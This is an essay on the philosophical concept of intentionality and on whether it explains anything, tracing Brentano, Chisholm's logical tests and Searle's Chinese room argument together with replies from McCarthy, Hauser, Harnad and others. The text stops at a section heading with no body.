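# Intentionality: whether the word explains anything, and whether machines need it to mean what they say

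## What intentionality means

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A belief that Paris is in France is about Paris, and a hope for rain is about rain, but a puddle is not about anything. The German philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, and philosophers have used it since to ask how one thing can represent another. It became central to arguments about machines in 1980, when the American philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, because running a program is not enough to give it intentionality. Some of his critics answered that the word only names something nobody yet understands about minds, without explaining it.

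Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the closest thing to a synonym. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* lists many states that have it, including beliefs about today's weather, the desire that a mosquito buzz off, regrets, memories and perceptions, as well as some things outside the mind, such as pictures, signposts and words. A related term is content, which is what is thought or said in a thought or sentence, for instance that it is raining. Another is reference, the relation between a word or thought and the thing it picks out, as "Paris" picks out Paris.

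### Two words it is easy to confuse it with

In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, which is easily confused with the everyday sense of "intentional" as "on purpose". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the philosophical term to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow that can be aimed at different targets. An intention to buy an umbrella has intentionality because it is about buying an umbrella. Fears and memories have it too, though nobody chooses them and they may lead to no action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) allows only a "peripheral connection" between the philosophical and everyday ideas. Asking whether a machine has intentionality is therefore different from asking whether it does things deliberately.

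The other similar word is "intension", with an s, a term from logic. The extension of an expression is the set of things it is true of. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, since every creature with one has the other, but they don't mean the same thing, so logicians say they differ in intension. Intensionality is a feature of words and sentences, while intentionality is primarily a feature of mental states. People confuse the two because sentences that report beliefs are usually intensional.

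### Brentano's claim and the missing object

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano held that every mental phenomenon has an object: in love something is loved, in judgement something is affirmed or denied, and in desire something is desired. He used this feature, intentionality, to distinguish the mental from everything else, writing that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it."

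Brentano called the way in which the object is present "intentional inexistence". Scholars still dispute whether he meant that the object exists in the mind, that it need not exist, or both. The underlying puzzle is that a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists. In an appendix of 1911, Brentano compared thinking with ordinary relations. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both exist. When someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist, so he suggested calling the connection "quasi-relational".

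Alexius Meinong, a student of Brentano's, tried to supply the missing object by supposing that the fountain of youth is an object that has the property of being a fountain but lacks the property of existing. Most analytic philosophers have rejected such objects. Roderick Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, reports that Brentano also came to insist that there are no "inexistent" objects. Chisholm takes the point of Brentano's doctrine to be that there is a peculiar kind of mental phenomenon without a peculiar kind of object to go with it.

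Intentionality is puzzling even when its object is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is a state of Ava, presumably something in her head, yet it is essential to the belief that it is about Jospin, whom she may never have seen. Unlike kicking him, believing something about him doesn't require her to be near him. The puzzle is what connects the state in her head to him.

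Brentano's claim has two obvious weaknesses as a definition of the mental. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to undirected anxiety, depression and elation, which are mental but don't seem to be about anything in particular. The other problem is that sentences are about things without being mental. The usual reply is that sentences get their aboutness from people, which matters a good deal for computers.

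### Tests on sentences

Chisholm tried to make Brentano's claim precise by looking at the sentences people use to describe minds. *Perceiving* (1957) has the fullest version, which gives three marks of an intentional sentence.

The first concerns existence. A simple sentence containing a name or description is intentional if neither the sentence nor its denial implies that there is, or that there isn't, anything answering to that name or description. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" is intentional because, whether or not there were any honest men, he could have looked for one or not looked. "Diogenes sits in his tub" is not, since it implies that there is a tub. In logical notation, we can infer ∃*x* (Diogenes sits in *x*), "there is something he sits in", from "Diogenes sits in *a*", but we cannot infer ∃*x* (Diogenes looks for *x*) from "Diogenes looks for *a*".

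A second mark covers sentences with a clause inside them. Such a sentence has the mark if neither it nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes, because both it and its denial leave open whether there are tigers in India. "He succeeded in visiting India" fails because it implies that he went. "He is able to visit India" leaves open whether he goes, but it also fails, because its denial implies that he doesn't go.

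For the third mark, the test is to swap one name or description for another of the same thing. Chisholm takes an example from the Second World War:

- A: In 1944 most of us knew that Eisenhower was the one in command.
- E: Eisenhower was the man who was to succeed Truman.
- B: In 1944 most of us knew that the man who was to succeed Truman was the one in command.

A and E are true and B is false. Nothing like this happens with a plain physical description. If Eisenhower was standing in a room in 1944, then the man who would succeed Truman was standing in that room, whether or not anyone knew it.

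Chisholm then restated Brentano's thesis as the claim that we can describe everything merely physical without intentional sentences, but need them to describe believing, wanting or perceiving, unless we introduce special terms that we don't need for anything physical. He allowed a possible exception for physical comparisons such as "Some lizards look like dragons". "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" is also intentional by the tests, but he considered it harmless because we can replace it, without losing anything, with a sentence about which keys to press and what then appears on the slip.

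Beliefs are hard to define without using intentional words. Rudolf Carnap had proposed, roughly, that the intension of a word for a speaker is the condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Chisholm imagines Karl, a German speaker, who mistakes a fox for a dog and says "Hund". The fox has met the condition, so by Carnap's definition it falls under Karl's word for dogs. We could say instead that Karl must *believe* the object meets the condition, but this uses the word the definition was supposed to help eliminate. Willard Van Orman Quine agreed in 1960 that nobody can define intentional words in other terms, but he was much less sympathetic to using them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought we must either give up the view that everything is physical or dismiss talk of beliefs and desires as baseless.

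The tests don't work as a definition of intentionality. "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" implies that Cicero did denounce him, so it fails the existence and truth tests, although knowledge is surely about something. (It does pass the swapping test, since Tom may not know that Cicero was also called Tully.) Reports of plain seeing fail even the swapping test. Anybody who saw the French writer Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, because Ajar was Gary. The tests also err in the other direction. Suppose it is a law of nature that all Ps are Q, and every Q happens to be R. It doesn't follow that it is a law that all Ps are R, so statements of law pass the swapping test, though a law of nature is not about its subject in the way a belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a report can have these logical features without reporting intentionality, and can lack them while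 reporting it. The tests seem to me to pick out a common symptom of intentionality.

### Searle's analysis, with a belief and a desire about rain

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle turned from the reports back to the states themselves. He drew on his earlier work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting and ordering. As Nicholas Georgalis summarises the theory, an intentional state combines a representative content with a psychological mode. The mode is the attitude someone takes to the content, such as believing or desiring it.

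Suppose a farmer hears tapping on the roof at night and believes that it is raining. Her neighbour hears nothing and wants it to be raining. Her belief and his desire are different attitudes with the same content, that it is raining. They also have the same conditions of satisfaction, Searle's term for what has to be the case for a belief to be true or a desire to be fulfilled. If it is raining, her belief is true and his desire is fulfilled.

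Now suppose that the tapping came from a branch and the sky is clear. The farmer's belief is false, and she ought to drop it once she looks out of the window. Her neighbour isn't mistaken to want rain, but the weather would have to change to fulfil his desire. Searle calls this difference direction of fit. A belief has a mind-to-world direction, because it is supposed to match the world, and a desire has a world-to-mind direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the underlying idea to Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 described a shopping list that a customer uses as instructions and a detective uses as a record of what the customer buys. If the list doesn't match the purchases, the customer has made a mistake in shopping, whereas the detective has made one in writing. Searle also allowed for states with no direction of fit. Someone who is glad that it is raining takes the rain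 for granted, and is neither reporting it nor asking for it.

This makes Brentano's missing object much less mysterious. The neighbour's desire for rain has definite conditions of satisfaction even on a dry night, so it doesn't need a non-existent rain as its object. This also makes sense of the Eisenhower example, because on Searle's account a content represents its object under some aspect. People in 1944 thought of Eisenhower as the commander, not as a future president.

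The analysis doesn't explain aboutness in other terms, because "represents" and "satisfaction" belong to the same family of words as "about". Someone who accepts every step can still ask what in the farmer's head, or in the relation between her head and the sky, gives her state those satisfaction conditions and no others.

### Original and derived intentionality

The sentence "It is raining" also has conditions of satisfaction, though it is only ink or sound. Philosophers usually say that its intentionality is derived, meaning that it is about the weather only because people use it that way. Original intentionality, which Searle calls intrinsic, doesn't depend on anyone's use or interpretation. Chisholm had already made a similar point, that the German word *Einhorn* refers to unicorns only in the sense that German speakers use it to refer to them.

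Searle explained the distinction in 1980 when he replied to critics of his Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. He used three cases:

- Someone says that Jimmy Carter, then president, believes he can win the election. This states a psychological fact about Carter, truly or falsely, and the intentionality is intrinsic.
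- Someone says that the sentence "Es regnet" means that it's raining. Nobody who says so credits the sentence with a mental state. It is a way of saying what German speakers mean when they utter it literally.
- The computer scientist John McCarthy maintained that thermostats have beliefs. Searle asked why people talk about thermostats like this at all, and answered that people designed them for their own purposes, to do the sort of thing that people do on the basis of beliefs and desires. Talk of a thermostat's beliefs therefore depends on the intentionality of designers and users. He thought the same about cars, adding machines and computers.

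Searle's conclusion was stricter than the word "derived" suggests. In 1980 he held that the only intentional mental states are intrinsic ones, and that anything else we call intentional is a manner of speaking, which he called "observer-relative" ascription. He did not always put it so strictly. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describing his position in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), calls linguistic meaning "derived intentionality" that rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain. If derived intentionality is a lesser grade of real intentionality, a computer whose symbols have it already has a little, whereas on the 1980 wording it has none.

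Carter and "Es regnet" are easy to classify, and hardly anyone would object, but McCarthy did object in the case of the thermostat. Searle granted that his claim about thermostats was empirical and that a discovery could overturn it. But the discovery he had in mind was that thermostats, by some miracle, had nervous systems capable of supporting mental states. That is little help in judging a machine that behaves intelligently but has no nervous system. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, arguing that human intentionality is itself a product of natural selection.

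### Three jobs for one word

It helps here to distinguish three uses of words. A doctor who writes "rash" names something she can see. If several patients have the same rash and she writes that an "agent" is causing it, she marks a cause she hasn't identified. If she later finds a virus and can say how it produces the rash and why one person gets it and another doesn't, she has an explanation.

"Intentionality" clearly names the difference between beliefs, which are about things, and puddles, which are not. Brentano's objects, the tests on sentences and Searle's directions of fit all describe that difference more exactly. Someone who says that brains produce intentionality and that running a program doesn't, but can't say what the brain contributes, is using the word at least partly to mark an unknown cause. Someone who says that a person understands Chinese *because* she has intentionality,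 and that a computer fails to understand *because* it lacks it, is offering the word as an explanation. Searle and his critics can agree that people have thoughts about the weather, but they disagree about which of these three ways he is using the word when he argues against the computer.

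## How Searle used intentionality against machine understanding

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, we say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views of such work. "Weak AI" is the view that the computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, and he did not object to it. "Strong AI" is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it. He set out to refute strong AI for every possible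 program, not just Schank's.

### The room

Suppose a man who speaks English and no Chinese is alone in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another only by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes other Chinese symbols back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program and the symbols he returns answers, but he doesn't know this. With practice he gets so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but there he knows what the words mean.

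The man does by hand what the computer does electronically. Alan Turing had already used this idea in the 1940s, when he wrote a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions that someone could follow without knowing how to play. Searle, who cast himself as the man, thought it obvious that he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories. The computer has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it doesn't understand them either.

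The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts this into two premises and a conclusion:

- If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
- I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
- Therefore strong AI is false.

The word "intentionality" does not appear in it. Someone who had never met the word could follow this argument and accept or reject it.

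### Where "intentionality" comes in

The word arrives when Searle states his wider thesis. The abstract of his paper has five propositions, which come to this:

1. Certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality. (He assumes this as an empirical fact.)
2. Running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality.
3. So the brain does not produce intentionality by running a program. (From 1 and 2.)
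4. Anything that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. (He calls this a trivial consequence of 1.)
5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs, and would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers. (From 2 and 4.)

The room supports only the second proposition, and it needs an extra step to do so. We notice that the man doesn't understand, and from this we have to infer that he lacks the relevant intentionality. Searle says in a note that understanding requires both having intentional states and their being true or successful. So a person can fail to understand a story and still have intentional states about it, for example by mistaking the hamburger for a sandwich. The man in the room gets no thoughts about hamburgers from the Chinese symbols, right or wrong, so in his case the inference looks safe.

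We could replace "intentionality" with "understanding" in all five propositions without damaging the logic. But "intentionality" makes the claim broader, since beliefs, desires and perceptions have it too, and the second proposition denies that a program alone could produce any of them. It also leads to Searle's explanation of why the man fails, which is that symbol manipulation by itself has "only a syntax but no semantics". (Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what they mean.) Aboutness is now part of the explanation of the man's failure as well as a name for what he lacks.

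Searle asked what he has when he reads English that he lacks when he handles Chinese, and why we couldn't give it to a machine. He answered that he is a certain sort of organism, with a biological structure that can, under certain conditions, produce understanding and other intentional phenomena. This answer doesn't explain how the structure produces them, which is why critics complained that his phrase "causal powers" is empty.

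Even if we know exactly what causal powers are, the fourth proposition is ambiguous. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, points out that "equal causal powers" has two readings. If it means equally able to produce intentionality, the proposition is trivial, as Searle intended, but gives us no reason to think that computers lack the powers. If it means equal in every respect, the proposition doesn't follow from the first one. Dynamite and atomic bombs can both cause death, for example, but dynamite is far less powerful.

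Searle later compared the brain to a petrol engine that drives a car at seventy-five miles an hour, and said that a diesel engine would need at least the same power output to do the same. Hauser replies that knowing how petrol engines produce power would not tell us what else can produce it. An electric motor, for example, produces horsepower without any cylinder displacement. Likewise, if some chemical turned out to be essential to thought in brains, a computer without it might still think by other means. I think Hauser is right, so the fifth proposition can't rule out any particular machine unless somebody first finds out what it takes to produce intentionality.

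### The version with axioms

Searle gave a tidier version in the 1980s, and by 1990, in *Scientific American*, he was presenting it as a derivation from axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets it out in full. The part that concerns programs is short:

- A1: Programs are purely a matter of form, or syntax.
- A2: Minds have mental contents, and so they have semantics.
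- A3: Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
- C1: So programs alone neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

Searle then added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and drew conclusions about causal powers much like those of 1980. He worded one of them more carefully than before, saying that brains cannot produce minds *solely* by running a program. This leaves open the possibility that they run one and also do something else.

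These axioms no longer use the word "intentionality", but "mental contents" plays the same role in A2. Few people would deny A2, since a belief that it is raining has a content. The problems are with A1 and A3, and with how they fit together.

Hauser translated the axioms into logic. Read P as "is a program of the right kind", F as "is formal", S as "has semantics" and M as "is a mind":

- A1: ∀*x* (P*x* → F*x*)
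- A2: ∀*x* (M*x* → S*x*)
- A3: ¬∀*x* (F*x* → S*x*)
- C1: ¬∀*x* (P*x* → M*x*)

This argument is invalid. A3 now means only that some formal things lack semantics, and the uninterpreted symbols a logic teacher writes on a blackboard are enough to make it true. Every program of the right kind could still have semantics and be a mind, in which case the axioms would be true and the conclusion false.

Hauser also tried a stronger version, in which being a program is a purely formal property and no formal property guarantees semantics. This version is valid, but he thinks its first premise is false. Nobody supposes that a program stored on a diskette thinks. Only a running program might, and it has the same form as the stored one, so the difference between them isn't formal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers made a similar point with a parody: recipes are syntactic,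 syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

These objections seriously weaken the axioms but do much less damage to the room thought experiment, because the man in the room *is* running the program. Hauser notes that we can skip A1 and A3 and argue directly that minds have semantics, that the room shows that running the program doesn't suffice for semantics, and hence that it doesn't suffice for a mind. This argument is valid, but it depends on the thought experiment. Philosophers usually take the experiment to be the evidence for A3, while Searle says in his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), that the argument rests on A3 as a "simple logical truth". If A3 is a logical truth about uninterpreted symbols, it doesn't settle what happens in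 a working machine, and if it is a claim about working machines, it needs the room as evidence.

In the same address Searle revised his view of A1. He argued that nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 unless somebody treats it as one, so even the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. He called this a separate argument, and admitted that in 1980 he had assumed that computers have a syntax. Critics such as Ned Block answered that a computer, unlike a wall, would also have gone through the right states if its input had been different.

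### How many readings a text allows

In *Scientific American*, Searle illustrated A3 with the testable claim that there is no limit to the interpretations people could assign to the symbols. He imagined the man getting bored and deciding to read the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock-market predictions.

John McCarthy, a computer scientist who had credited thermostats with beliefs, replied to Searle in a draft, *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (McCarthy, 1989). He imagines someone reading the Chinese character for "dog" as "IBM". With some ingenuity, this reader can find meanings for the other characters that turn the first sentence into a prediction about shares. But when the character for "dog" appears again, it must still mean "IBM", and the reader has already given meanings to some of the characters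 around it. Very soon he reaches a sentence that makes no sense however he reads the remaining characters.

Ciphers show how little text this takes. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, and McCarthy says that an English message longer than about 20 letters generally has only one solution. A rough calculation gives a similar length. There are 26! ways to pair off the letters, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits. A random letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, but McCarthy estimates that a letter of English carries only about one because English is so predictable. Each letter of the message therefore provides about 3.7 bits for ruling out wrong keys, so the message needs about 88 ÷ 3.7, or 24, letters. McCarthy thought that Chinese would need more text, but surely no more than a few hundred characters.

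Somebody could still construct a language in which a long Chinese conversation is a stock-market prediction. But McCarthy says the description of that language would almost certainly be as long as the conversation and would have to grow with it, so no child could ever learn the language. He challenged Searle to devise such a language for one page of dialogue from a Chinese novel.

I think this is a good answer to Searle's illustration, because the form of a long text very tightly constrains what it can sensibly mean. It is a weaker answer to A3. The calculation works because the codebreaker knows English and expects the solution to be English, which is where the 3.7 bits come from. If the tide happened to arrange pebbles into a coded message of 200 letters, the message would have just one workable solution, but nobody would have meant anything by it. A text can therefore have a unique best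 reading without original intentionality, and Searle claimed that the man's symbols have no meaning *for him*.

McCarthy replied that if a single assignment of beliefs and goals makes sense of everything a system does, it is "optional" whether we say that the system really has them. He added that we have no better basis for crediting each other with mental states.

### One man and two systems

The reply that Searle met at Berkeley grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but says that he is only part of a system that does, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle found it hard to believe that adding bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce a system that does. His main answer was to suppose that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols and does all the work in his head, even outdoors. Everything in the system is then in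 the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, thought that once the man had memorized the rules, his body would house two systems. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions for understanding. Computers house two systems in this way all the time, when one program interprets another. In the draft letter of 1989, McCarthy called the man and the process Man1 and Man2.

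Searle had foreseen something like this. He said the supposed Chinese subsystem is nothing like the English one. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". The only reason he saw to believe in a second understander was that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough was the question in dispute. He thought that if an input, an output and a process in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that our stomachs understand too.

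But we can tell the two systems apart by more than the quality of the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument in which David Cole imagines a fuller conversation. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be about the man in the room. They will reflect memories and opinions that he doesn't have, and his own play no part in producing them. A second program could answer in Korean with different memories and deny knowing any Chinese. So if anybody in the room understands Chinese, it isn't the man, and we should expect him not to understand it.

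Jack Copeland also challenged the inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. A part of a person may be able to do something the person can't. For example, parts of our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve one ourselves.

I think this reply shows that the room is not a proof, because Searle gets from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands" by assuming that no process the man carries out could have a mind of its own. But the reply gives no positive reason to believe in Dr. Jekyll apart from his conversation, so anyone who already thought that good conversation is not enough can still think so.

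### Putting the room in a robot

Another reply, from Yale, was that the man doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger because nothing connects the symbol with hamburgers, which most of us have seen and eaten. The proposed remedy was to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could move about and handle things.

Searle first remarked that this reply gives up strong AI as he had defined it, since it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. To him they are just more squiggles to process. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states.

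This answer assumes that the connection has to be visible to the man. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed in 1980 that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a computer might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. A little man sitting in the robot's head is not the right connection, but that doesn't mean no connection would do. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections are, and causal theories of reference try to identify them. So Searle is right that running a program is not enough, but his example doesn't show that the robot has no intentional states.

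Searle used a similar thought experiment against people who proposed to simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Suppose the man operates a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse, opening and closing valves according to the program until the Chinese answer comes out at the other end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this changes the argument. The original room relied on something the man could report about himself, but he has no inside view of the pipes, so we are relying on our sense that plumbing doesn't understand things.

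Searle conceded that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think that a robot with a simulated brain and behaviour indistinguishable from a person's had intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should change our minds once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

### Simulated rain

Searle also had a simpler reason to doubt machine understanding, which many people remember better than the five propositions. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get them wet, or a simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down. He saw no more reason to suppose that a computer simulation of understanding actually understands anything.

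The comparison defeats the argument that a computer must understand because it simulates something that does, but it doesn't show that understanding is like rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether an artificial heart simulates a heart or is one made of different material, and whether people with artificial legs walk or only simulate walking. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of a thing is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organized. A simulated storm isn't a storm because rain needs water, but two people who send each other moves by post are playing chess, because the game doesn't need physical pieces.

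Searle and his opponents disagree about whether understanding is more like rain, which a computer can only simulate, or more like chess, which a computer can play. Searle said that intentionality was as likely as photosynthesis or lactation to depend on the biochemistry it comes from. This is a reasonable guess about a biological phenomenon, but the Chinese room doesn't support it, because the thought experiment is about what programs can't do by themselves, not about biochemistry.

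### What the argument refutes

The psychologist Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's paper, together with 27 commentaries. He was not impressed at first, and in 1989 he published a critique of it. When he later asked Searle to read the critique, Searle replied that they agreed on the essential point. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, blames the two decades of confusion partly on the name "strong AI", a position that nobody was quite ready to own. He replaces it with computationalism, which many people really did hold, and states it in three tenets:

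1. Mental states are just computational states, which is to say, implementations of the right program.
2. Computational states do not depend on the hardware. Quite different physical systems can be in the same one.
3. There is no stronger empirical test for mental states than whether a system's performance is indistinguishable from ours.

Suppose all this is true and a computer can carry on a lifelong correspondence in Chinese as a real pen pal would. By the third tenet, we have the best possible evidence that it understands Chinese. By the first, its understanding is a computational state. By the second, anything else that runs the same program is in the same state, including Searle once he has memorized it. But Searle doesn't understand Chinese, so computationalism is false.

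Harnad's version also explains why such an odd thought experiment seemed to work. Normally nobody can check whether another being has a mental state, because nobody can become another being. But if the state is purely computational, Searle can enter it himself and see whether he understands anything as a result. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". It assumes that Searle would be conscious of any such understanding, which Harnad accepts.

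The reconstruction makes it easier to see which replies fail. Some critics said that a man with a rulebook would be far too slow, and Hauser doubts that a person could run such a program quickly or accurately enough to pass for a Chinese speaker. Harnad answers that these limits are not a problem in principle, and that anyone who says the computer is the right sort of hardware and Searle the wrong sort has given up the second tenet. But the reconstruction doesn't fully answer McCarthy. Harnad regards a second mind inside Searle's head as a desperate speculation, of the kind that could save any theory, though he allows that such speculations show the argument is not a proof. He thinks the argument's conclusion is the only plausible prediction given what we know.

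The argument also applies only to systems that are purely computational. Searle has to be the entire system, and he can't be if it includes parts he can't memorize, such as a camera. Harnad therefore thinks the argument doesn't work against a robot that has to match our dealings with objects as well as our conversation, or against a hybrid that is only partly computational. He agrees with Searle that thinking can't be *just* computation, but he doesn't think the argument gives any reason to deny that computation is part of it, or obliges anyone to study the brain instead.

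Harnad's reconstruction does not use the term "intentionality". He needs only a mental state that a computer is supposed to have because of its program, and a man who can say that he lacks that state.

### Whether a machine could think

Searle denied only that something could think *solely* because it is a computer with the right program, a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. He said that machines can obviously think, because we are such machines. He thought a man-made machine could think too if somebody could duplicate the relevant causes, perhaps using different chemical principles from ours. He even accepted that a digital computer could think, in the sense that brains can be described as running any number of programs, and brains think.

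Some people at Berkeley told Searle that if intentionality needs special causal processes, engineers would eventually build devices that have them. He had no objection, but said this was no longer the thesis he was attacking, which was that mental processes are computational processes over formal symbols. In *Scientific American* he wrote that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". His argument is therefore compatible with a computer that understands Chinese, as long as something besides its program is responsible for the understanding.

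Searle didn't always keep to this. In 1980 he also dismissed possible computer materials such as stones, toilet paper and water pipes as "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality. Hauser quotes him as saying in 1990 that artificial intelligence is "scientifically" out of the question. These are claims about what materials can do, and the Chinese room argument doesn't establish them.

Searle also restated the argument's conclusion in 2010, saying it had shown that implementing a program is not by itself sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the original argument, which was about understanding, doesn't directly support this restatement. The objection seems too strong about intentionality, which appears in all five propositions of the 1980 abstract and is a short step from understanding. It is fair about consciousness, which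 the abstract doesn't mention. Someone might accept that programs can't produce consciousness and still think they can produce understanding. Conversely, a robot might be as conscious as a dog, with a dog's beliefs and desires, and understand no language.

What remains of Searle's 1980 position is an empirical question about which materials can produce intentionality. Searle said that Martians might have it although their brains are made of different stuff, and that finding out would be rather like finding out whether photosynthesis can work without chlorophyll. But a chemist can test for the sugar that photosynthesis produces, and we have no comparable test for intentionality. Searle said that we attribute intentionality to apes and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. With a Martian we would have only the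 behaviour, and the Chinese room argument was supposed to show that behaviour is not enough.

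## The charge that the word covers ignorance

Searle claimed that brains have the causal powers to produce intentionality, but he admitted that nobody knew how they do it. Many of the 1980 commentators on his paper seized on this admission, suspecting that the words "intentionality" and "causal powers" hid a gap in his knowledge. A word that marks where we want an explanation without supplying one is a placeholder, and science has had both good and bad ones. The critics' complaints vary widely, and Searle answered some much better than others.

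### What "causal powers" adds

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn complained that Searle never spells out what having different causal powers from ours means, "other than not being capable of intentionality". If someone asks why a computer that answers questions in Chinese doesn't understand Chinese, Searle's answer is that it lacks the causal powers of the brain. If she asks which powers, the answer is the ones that produce intentionality. But understanding is an example of intentionality, so this only returns her to her first question. Searle meant it as a trivial consequence that anything with intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and a trivial consequence can't tell her anything new about computers.

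One of Searle's own replies comes close to confirming the complaint. Jerry Fodor, who thought that a machine needed the right kind of causal connection to the world, couldn't say what kind that was, and Searle offered to tell him. The right kind is "any form of causation sufficient to produce intentional content in the agent". This is true, but nobody could use it to check a machine. (Fodor's phrase "the right kind" was no more informative, so Searle was only repaying him in the same coin.)

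Searle gave a similar answer to the philosopher John Haugeland, who imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a thin coating that stops them from firing. A demon who knows only English stimulates the neurons as if they had fired. Haugeland said that she still understands Chinese, although her neurons have lost the right causal powers and only the demon has them. Searle replied that her neurons still have the powers and just need some help. He added that if somebody had to wake him in the morning by massaging his head, it wouldn't follow that his brain lacked the capacity for consciousness. He thought that a simulation would produce the real effects if it worked at "a low enough level" to reproduce the causes and not merely describe them. But he gave no way to tell whether a level is low enough, except by whether the effects appear.

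In Pylyshyn's more famous case, surgeons replace the cells of your brain, a few at a time, with computer chips programmed to give the same outputs for the same inputs as the cells they replace. Pylyshyn said that, on Searle's view, you would probably keep talking exactly as you do now, except that you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Your words would become noises that the circuits caused you to make. Pylyshyn found this astonishing and expected his readers to agree.

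Searle answered that he had never said chips can't have intentionality. He had no proof that they can't, and he thought doctors repairing a damaged brain might one day find out whether silicon could produce it. He insisted only that chips wouldn't have intentionality *just because* they ran the right program.

Whitmer defends Searle with almost the same operation in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*. He imagines replacing every neuron with a microchip that exactly matches it, and thinks Searle would accept that the patient keeps her intentional states because all the causal relations are intact. So a critic took Searle's theory to imply that the patient stops meaning anything, a defender took it to imply that she doesn't, and Searle said the question was open. People could hardly disagree like this if "causal powers" referred to something definite.

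Whitmer does try to make it definite. He says the parts of a human brain affect one another through biochemical electrical currents, and another brain has the same causal powers if its parts can work in the same or an analogous way. He concludes that a non-human brain will have our intentional states *only if* its parts interact electrically as ours do. This doesn't follow, because his first premise is that having the brain's powers is enough for having intentional states, which leaves room for other ways of getting them. "Analogous" is also vague enough that it could include an ordinary computer, whose parts interact electrically too.

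Pylyshyn also argued that the brain's material can't be what matters. The man who memorizes Searle's rulebook has a human brain, so he is made of the right material, yet he is supposed to lack the relevant intentionality. This shows only that the right material isn't enough. Searle can say that the man's brain has the powers but isn't using them on the Chinese symbols. But then whether someone understands Chinese depends on what their brain is doing, which is exactly what Searle's opponents hoped to describe with a program. Searle would need to say what else about the brain's activity matters.

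### Ignorance about people

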